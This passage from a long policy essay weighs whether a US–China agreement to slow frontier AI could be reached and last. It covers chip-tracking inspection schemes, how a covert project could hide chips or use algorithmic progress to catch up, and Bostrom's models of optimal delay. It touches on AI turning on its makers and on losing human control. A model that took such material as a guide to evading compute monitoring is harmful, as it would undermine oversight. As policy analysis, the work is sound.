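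In the institute's polling that year, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in 2023 had found that 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity's future. These results suggest that an American president who sought an agreement would find the public receptive, though people can agree with a statement in a poll without caring enough to vote on it. The results don't show that concern is growing, because the two polls asked different questions.

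The evidence from governments is also mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Yet President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which is some evidence against the view that American leaders have come to take the risk more seriously.

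Since then the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries share a risk from AI but that competition looms.

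When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the time (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

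Bessent's remark suggests why this agreement was easier to reach than a slowdown would be. Neither country gives up its place in the race by promising to keep a human involved in military decisions. The meetings are therefore weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on its AI's capabilities. They are better evidence that the two governments can negotiate about AI, and officials can use the incident channel to raise harder subjects.

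*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call for a wider agreement, in which nations accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham hopes to secure a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

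The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A country could do all three and still develop AI as fast as it could. But if Burnham is serious that humans must always keep control, and his government's experts can't show that safety methods will work on stronger systems, a limit on those systems is a natural next demand.

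The companies' position has moved too. OpenAI responded to the employees' statement on pacing AI by saying that progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to slow it (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). Kokotajlo found the response very encouraging because companies had previously said they would race by default, though it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything now.

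Shortly after the October 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the plan to argue that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. That is a reason against a lone American pause, but it doesn't show how China would respond to an offer to stop together. On balance, the events of 2025 and 2026 have made talks more likely, but neither government has yet offered to make a concession that would slow its own AI development.

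### Estimating the chance from past cases

Researchers can also estimate feasibility by looking at what governments have done before, and Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp have developed a way to do this for climate policy. If a plan for limiting global warming required a country to close half its coal power stations in ten years, they would look for countries that had made comparable cuts, and compare the countries' wealth, quality of government and dependence on coal. They call the map of these cases a "feasibility space". A target looks feasible if it is near many past successes, and doubtful if it is far from all of them. They combine this "outside view" with an "inside view", which examines what would help or hinder the particular policy.

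It is hard to know which cases to include when estimating the odds of an AI agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) mentions the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Kokotajlo thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that should make an agreement more attractive. He thinks a country's AIs might well turn on it, which its missiles are very unlikely to do. A president might also use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with missiles, so other politicians have a reason to want limits. Other differences, such as the private fortunes invested in AI, make an agreement less attractive.

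Kokotajlo prefers to compare *Plan A* with cooperation between the Americans and the Soviets during the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies and kept spying on each other, but their officials coordinated constantly. The comparison shows how quickly a common danger can change relations between rivals. However, Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government needed persuading that the danger was real. They were also working together to build more weapons, which is easier to sustain than a joint decision not to build a weapon.

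The success rate of past attempts also depends on what we count. If there had been 50 dangerous military technologies, and rival powers had seriously tried to limit ten of them and reached agreements on five, the success rate would be 10 per cent of all the technologies but 50 per cent of the serious attempts. The first figure is like a forecast, and the second is like the conditional account's measure of feasibility. A critic who points out that states rarely give up powerful technologies is using the first, which is little evidence of how an attempt would go.

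Whichever reference class we use, it contains few cases, and none is very close to a US–China agreement to hold back a technology that both expect to transform their economies. This lack of precedents should lower our confidence, but it can't show that an agreement is infeasible. In 1960 nobody could have pointed to a case of one superpower letting another inspect its nuclear weapons, but START allowed such inspections about three decades later. For an unprecedented agreement, we have to rely mostly on the inside view, and people who disagree about the incentives will reach very different estimates.

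### The closing window

START came decades after the first nuclear weapons, but governments may have less time to reach an agreement on AI. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped to draft its proposed halt, argues that governments could decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. His argument assumes limits on training like those MIRI proposes. Such limits are practical while advanced training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in a few large data centres, but they become harder to enforce as chips spread and researchers learn to train models on many small clusters at once.

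Better methods also reduce the computing power that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. MIRI's draft allows training runs of up to 10^24 operations and sets the threshold for monitoring at 10^22. Training a model that takes 10^24 operations today would fall below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years at the slowest estimated rate, and in a little over one year at the fastest. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller groups of chips. The draft restricts research partly to slow this process, but the restrictions would apply only after governments adopt it.

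The largest change would come if someone trained a model that was itself catastrophically dangerous, or that could develop such a model. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few would be enough to run the finished model. A government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett sorts the developments that could close the window by how easily governments could reverse them:

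| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip production in more countries; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspection |

The political obstacles in the last row are among the main reasons people give for calling an agreement infeasible today, but they are also the obstacles governments could most easily remove. If we wait for them to disappear, we may face technical obstacles that political will cannot remove. People who call an agreement infeasible now and suggest waiting to see how the race develops may therefore be making an agreement less feasible.

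Political will may grow in the meantime, so the overall chance doesn't have to fall every year. With invented figures, it might change like this:

| Year | Chance that governments seriously try | Chance of success if they try | Overall chance that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 2029 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2031 | 60% | 5% | 3% |

By 2031 governments are six times as likely to attempt an agreement as in 2027, but only half as likely to reach one that works. Barnett admits that nobody knows when the window will close, and that we may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and starting to share information with rivals. None of this requires them to stop developing AI. If these measures kept the chance that an attempt in 2031 succeeds at 30 per cent instead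 of 5, the overall chance of reaching a working agreement that year would be 18 per cent.

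## Whether an agreement would last

An agreement reached in 2031 would achieve little if one side walked out in 2032. The chance of a useful outcome is therefore the product of two chances:

P(useful outcome) = P(agreement is reached) × P(it lasts long enough, given that it is reached)

Forecasts of a treaty usually cover only the chance of reaching it, not the chance that it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China could seek either a loose agreement, which relies on promises and reports, or a strict one with inspectors in the data centres. They have a 30 per cent chance of reaching the loose agreement, which would then have a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year. They have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the strict one, which would have a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Once reached, the loose agreement has a 0.8^n chance of surviving n years,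 and the strict one has a 0.95^n chance.

| Years it has to last | Useful outcome from the loose agreement | Useful outcome from the strict agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 8 | 5% | 10% |

If the work takes eight years, the strict agreement is twice as likely to succeed, although the governments are only half as likely to reach it.

The chance that an agreement would last also affects the chance of reaching one. Carlsmith points out that people are less likely to set up an agreement if they can foresee that it will fail. Good inspection can therefore make an agreement easier to reach as well as more durable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that strong verification has helped bring about agreements before.

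### What inspectors would have to check

Scher and Thiergart ask how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The basic task is to find the chips. They recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers may soon be able to spread a single training run over many small centres, which are easier to hide. Twenty centres with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one with 100,000. Advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could follow new ones from the start.

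Governments could begin with existing methods. They would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Later, chips could report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal, and a quick reply would show that it was nearby. But a spy who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

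Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One method is for a data centre to record every job its chips perform. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers both sides trust, and the centre then shows that its chips had too few hours left over for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. In two months, the centre could secretly exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement.

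A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. A model answering users' questions takes in and sends out only a little text, whereas training a model across many chips requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a slow link to the outside. The groups could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

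*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists two difficulties that affect any such scheme. The first is a trade-off between transparency and security, since an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. The second is that negative claims are hard to verify, because a country could still be hiding a training run however many inspections find nothing.

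Scher and Thiergart rate many of the individual methods as highly feasible, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. But the ratings assume worldwide political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Like the conditional account, they therefore leave out the chance that governments won't try. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

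Most of the methods also need years of development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for repeating declared jobs, which runs on a single rack of chips. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre. Money is a smaller obstacle than time. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for *Plan A* would cost less than $10 billion and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

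### The chips that inspectors miss

*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and the manufacturers' sales records would help trace the rest. If the estimate is right, a government that wanted to cheat could use at most about 1.5 per cent of the world's chips to do so.

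The median estimate in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is that a secret Chinese project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to a reader's comment on the suggestions for further work on the plan. The reply to that comment is that the figure doesn't yet allow for the chance of detection. Barnett estimated that training a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the hidden chips could be more than enough for the final training run. Whether the agreement would hold depends on how long the project would need to discover how to use them.

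### Catching up through better algorithms

Even a small project can catch up with a leader that has paused, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power required halves about every eight months. A project with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power would catch up after a tenfold fall, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with 1 per cent would need twice as many halvings, or about four and a half years.

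A newer estimate makes the problem look worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They used three families of Llama models to work out how much capability additional computing power provides, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. We can convert any such rate into a catch-up time:

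years to catch up = log(1 / project's share of the leader's computing power) / log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Project with 10% | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues find the ninefold rate when they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. Their estimate is very uncertain, because the three Llama families imply anything from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement each year. At the fiftyfold rate, a project with 1 per cent would catch up in about 14 months.

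All these times assume that algorithms would improve as fast during a pause as they do now. Carlsmith expects that they would improve more slowly if a pause substantially reduced work on AI capabilities and the computing power available for experiments. Researchers find better methods partly by trying many that fail, and each trial uses computing power. But AIs that do research could make algorithms improve faster than they have so far.

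*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), gives another reason to expect slower progress. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and measured the effect, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They think the innovations they didn't test add less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the improvement unexplained in small models.

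Their explanation is that the most important innovations help large models much more than small ones. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They estimate that two innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in computing power, and would slow if an agreement stopped that growth.

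But this result may do little to hold back a large covert project. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A government with a million hidden chips could train vastly larger models and could already use the innovations that work at scale.

### Why a covert project might need more than a decade

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, and gain a decisive advantage. That is much longer than any of the times in the table, partly because the project has to go well beyond a leader that has stopped, whereas in Carlsmith's calculation it only has to catch up.

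The group also assumes that progress depends heavily on computing power for research. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in that computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for a second tenfold cut, a project with 1 per cent of the computing power would need 36 years to do what would have taken one year in an open race, or about 12 years at the low end of the range.

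A covert project could go faster by copying the methods that *Plan A* requires legal projects to publish. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan restricts new algorithms and lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. It also suggests encouraging methods that work only at a very large scale, since a covert project would get little from them.

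An estimate of more than a decade is plausible if these restrictions work, but it is much less certain than the estimate of how many chips inspectors could find. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain. If someone discovered how to build superintelligence with a few thousand chips, finding 98.5 per cent of all chips would offer little protection. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks how the deal could survive such a discovery, since both governments could then run superintelligent AIs in secret. For the deal to last, each government would have to hold back out of fear of its own AI, even if it could no longer check on the other.

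The project would also have to stay hidden the whole time. If it had a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden for 12 years. The AI Futures Project, in a passage quoted by a reader of its blog, puts a covert project's overall chance of success in its scenario at less than 10 per cent and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader objects that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. This is a good reason for Americans to doubt China's motives. But if the project fails, the agreement has still given both countries more time to make AI safe.

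### How New START and the Iran deal ended

A country can end an agreement by leaving it, without cheating in secret. Neither New START nor the Iran deal ended because inspectors found a hidden arsenal.

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged data about their missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Both had an interest in knowing what the other had, and a small breach would have gained either country little because the other would still have had enough warheads to retaliate. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. But inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the conflict over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

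The Iran deal broke down much sooner, even though verification worked. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump, who had opposed the deal from the start, withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored sanctions, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

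New START lasted 12 years before its suspension and the Iran deal lasted a little over two, if we count them that way. That makes two breakdowns in about 14 combined years, or a one-in-seven chance of breakdown each year. At that rate, an AI agreement would have only about a 21 per cent chance of lasting a decade. This estimate is too pessimistic as a general rule because it uses only agreements that broke down. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has been in force since 1997. The AI Futures Project lists a more serious study of how often agreements decline as future work.

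An AI agreement might be less stable than New START because a country that left early could gain a decisive lead, whereas a few hundred additional warheads would not have let either nuclear power disarm the other. *Plan A* provides for destroying new data centres if the deal fails, which is meant to reduce the temptation to leave. Carlsmith suggests that threatening cyber or military attacks on forbidden projects may be needed as a last resort, despite the risk of war.

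Fear of losing control of AI gives each country a reason to stay in an agreement, but if the agreement prevented disasters, the next government might think the danger had been exaggerated.

### Whether a few years would be enough

How long an agreement needs to last depends on what people can do with the time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed, but that developing them would take much of the decade.

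Carlsmith has doubts about a halt lasting decades, but he is fairly confident that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially much longer. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

If he is right, an agreement that collapses early can still be worth having. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a quarter. After three years the risk has fallen by 29 percentage points, to 21 per cent. The next seven years lower it by only 18 more, to 3 per cent.

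This can change which agreement is better. Suppose that the loose and strict agreements would each last at most ten years, that only completed years of research count, and that a collapse does no harm of its own. Allowing for the chance of reaching each agreement, the loose one lowers the risk by about 7.5 points on average and the strict one by about 6. The loose agreement is now slightly better because researchers keep what they learned before it collapsed, whereas the strict one was far better when anything shorter than eight years counted as failure.

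Using the time well can also make an agreement harder to maintain. If governments want to approve new models as they become safe, someone has to examine the safety evidence, which may include a country's most valuable secrets. Within one country, a regulator can do this without passing the secrets to competitors. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would trust an international body whose staff might work for China, and leaked secrets could speed up covert projects. A complete halt would avoid this problem because there would be no new models to approve.

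People who think alignment will take several decades need much more from an agreement. Tracking chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so governments would eventually have to restrict research itself. One contributor to *Plan A* thinks severe limits on chip supply could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued. Carlsmith thinks governments could be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research only with a system of surveillance that would itself be frightening.

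## What delay and failed attempts would cost

If an agreement lasted several decades, more than a billion people alive today would die before it ended, most of them from disease and old age. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could save many of them, and that going without it would therefore also lead to deaths.

Kokotajlo compares even *Plan A* to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison for AI in general, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares us instead to a patient with advanced heart disease. Bypass surgery might kill the patient today, but without it the patient will probably die within months, although the risk on any one day is small. The patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

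If Bostrom is right, we may have reason to reject a long pause even if governments could easily arrange one.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence found a way to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, only about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, and the average person would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

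(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The general formula is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were both longer and twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life without improving its quality, the acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

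The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, at which 40 years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the acceptable risk to 44 per cent.

Few supporters of restraint want to give up superintelligence for ever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Suppose the risk from launching starts at p₀ and safety research cuts it by a fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives people alive today the longest lives on average is:

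t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for 40 and 1,400 years, without discounting:

| Yearly cut in the remaining AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
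| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are short. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. The delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

These results count against restraint less than the 97 per cent figure suggests. If a decade of restraint would cut the risk from 50 to 15 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, the risk would fall by about 11 per cent a year, and the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be about nine years. So someone who accepts his assumptions and those figures should want something about as slow as *Plan A*.

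Bostrom gets shorter delays from a more detailed model, in which safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one version, researchers cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If the system is five years away and the risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

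Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause works only if somebody is able to pause at the end. He notes that the front-runner's lead is only a few months, which is shorter than the pause he recommends. A pause longer than that lead would need an agreement, and governments have less time to arrange one if they hurry towards the finished system. His advice therefore gives governments a reason to start preparing inspections now, even if they don't want to pause yet.

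### Whose lives count, and who decides

These calculations include only people who are already alive. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In 2003 he had argued that, for the sake of future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1800 had 40 years left on average, a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of giving them 1,400 years and a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone would have been worth 56 years on average. By this count they should have taken it, and we would almost certainly not exist. Bostrom replied to critics that he would not argue that this way of counting is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible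 view and its implications are worth working out. That is reasonable, but it means nobody should cite 97 per cent as the risk we ought to accept overall.

*Full speed ahead!*, by Häggström, also objects to leaving out future people, and adds that Bostrom measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. Häggström guesses that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even 1 per cent. Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this in one model by making additional years worth less and less, which lengthens most delays only slightly. The model leaves out other reasons people have to refuse the gamble, such as caring about their country or their grandchildren's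 children.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life. Häggström thinks building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of people, though not of everyone. When another critic complained that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that we can study the consequences of a decision regardless of who ought to make it. That answer justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company launching superintelligence without asking anyone.

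The patients would also disagree with each other. If we apply Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer one.

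Häggström finally accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He fears that policymakers will read the paper as an argument for speed, while Bostrom can say that he only did some calculations. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It is fair to worry that others might misuse the paper, but that isn't evidence that the calculations are wrong.

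### What a year of delay has to achieve

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people a glaring moral omission, but he keeps the structure of Bostrom's argument. He compares how much a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI with the background risk from everything else during that year. For individuals, he puts the background risk at 0.75 per cent a year, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. For civilisation, he uses 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent a century, to cover existential catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

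Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both background risks, another year of delay is worthwhile for the survival of civilisation if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, and for the survival of people alive today if it cuts that risk by about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk this much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

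In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a quarter of what remains each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points. The tenth cuts it by 0.9 points, which still makes up for the year's deaths, but the eleventh cuts it by 0.7, which is slightly too little. If we care only about whether civilisation survives, delay remains worthwhile through the seventeenth year.

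Both figures are slightly too high when the risk from AI is high, because an early launch saves lives only if it doesn't end in disaster. If the launch has a 50 per cent chance of disaster, people alive today lose only 0.375 points from a year of waiting, rather than 0.75.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's estimate of an individual's background risk of death, 2.5 per cent a year, is much too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why he and Bostrom differ. Part of the reason is that Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left, although most people alive today will die late in that period. The current death rate is a better guide for a delay of a few years, but it becomes too low over several decades because the people now alive will grow old.

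The argument also gives supporters of restraint a reason not to demand near-certainty of safety. If the risk from AI has fallen to 0.5 per cent, further research can reduce it by at most half a percentage point, while five more years of delay would expose civilisation to about that much background risk. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who want a formal proof of safety, or who would keep pausing at a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

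At moderate risk, selfish and unselfish people can reach opposite conclusions about whether to delay. If the risk is 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes half a percentage point. That is enough to justify the delay for someone concerned with civilisation's survival, but not for someone concerned only with people alive today. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more. Sharing safety techniques might fail to reduce the danger, because it could persuade such actors to launch sooner.

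The economist Charles Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1 per cent risk would justify economically large measures. In Bostrom's model, launching at once is nearly always best when the risk is 1 per cent. These positions are compatible if the measures cost money but don't delay the launch, since we could spend heavily on safety research without postponing any cures.

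### If the world gets more or less dangerous in the meantime

Background risk could rise during a pause, because AI that falls short of superintelligence might help terrorists make bioweapons or help states start wars. If this raised civilisation's background risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, delay in the example above would be worthwhile for nine years instead of 17.

Weaker AI could also lower the background risk. If new medicines cut the yearly death rate from 0.75 to 0.25 per cent, people alive today would benefit from delay for 14 years instead of ten. Bostrom doubts that the death rate would fall quickly, because drugs need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

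He tests both possibilities in his more detailed model. These are the best pauses if the system is ready now, with future years discounted at 3 per cent:

| Deaths from other causes during the pause | AI risk 20% | AI risk 50% | AI risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual rate | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Usual rate | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| As low as after a successful launch | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |

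Several answers are the same because safety research slows sharply after 1.3 years and again after 6.3 years, so these are natural times to stop waiting.

The danger during a pause also depends on when it begins. If governments stop before AI can help design a pandemic, they avoid much of the additional background risk. If they follow Bostrom's slogan and stop afterwards, they face that risk throughout the pause. Carlsmith mentions this as an argument for pausing earlier. He also doubts that superintelligence would remove other dangers immediately, since the first years after its arrival might be dangerous too. If a launch would eliminate only half the background risk, each year of delay adds half as much risk as it would if a launch eliminated all of it.

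### Harms from trying and failing

So far we have assumed that governments can pause well and resume when they choose. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also mentions possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research.

For a long shot, the harms of failing matter much more than the harms of succeeding. In the earlier illustration, an attempt needed a 5.4 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. That threshold would rise to 6.3 per cent if success added five points of risk, to 16.7 per cent if failure added them, and to 18.9 per cent if the attempt added them whether or not it succeeded.

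Even a failed attempt to slow AI can cause political backlash. Bostrom fears that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public will ignore later warnings. Companies might also unite to play down the risks, and some campaigners might turn violent. The open letter of March 2023 is a partial test of the first fear. Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed it, yet the 2025 statement against superintelligence and the AI employees' statement on pacing both drew many signatures. Support might have grown faster without the letter, but it didn't discredit the cause.

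A campaign could also intensify the race, because a president who calls superintelligence too dangerous to build is telling military leaders how powerful it would be. This may have mattered a few years ago, but it probably doesn't matter much now that AI companies make the same point to investors.

Democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states mainly if an attempt at restraint partly failed, so that they held back and their rivals didn't. There is fairly good evidence that the United States would lose its lead if it paused alone, since Chinese companies are only months behind. There is much less evidence that China would then pull far enough ahead to dominate permanently. Offering talks doesn't require giving up any ground, and a government that pauses first can limit its losses by setting a date to resume if its rivals haven't joined.

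Carlsmith points out that a successful agreement might also help authoritarian countries, by giving them time to catch up or access to the leader's secrets. He thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this, and that the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is serious enough to weigh against the danger of losing control of AI.

Bostrom also worries that regulation could create paperwork without reducing the risk, and that a pause could drive research underground or towards less scrupulous developers. Both problems are familiar from other industries, so they are plausible, but their severity depends on how the regulation or pause is designed. A law that only makes companies file reports could easily become a formality. Research is harder to hide if it needs a data centre with 100,000 chips, so a pause aimed at such research would be less likely to drive it underground.

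### Harms from succeeding

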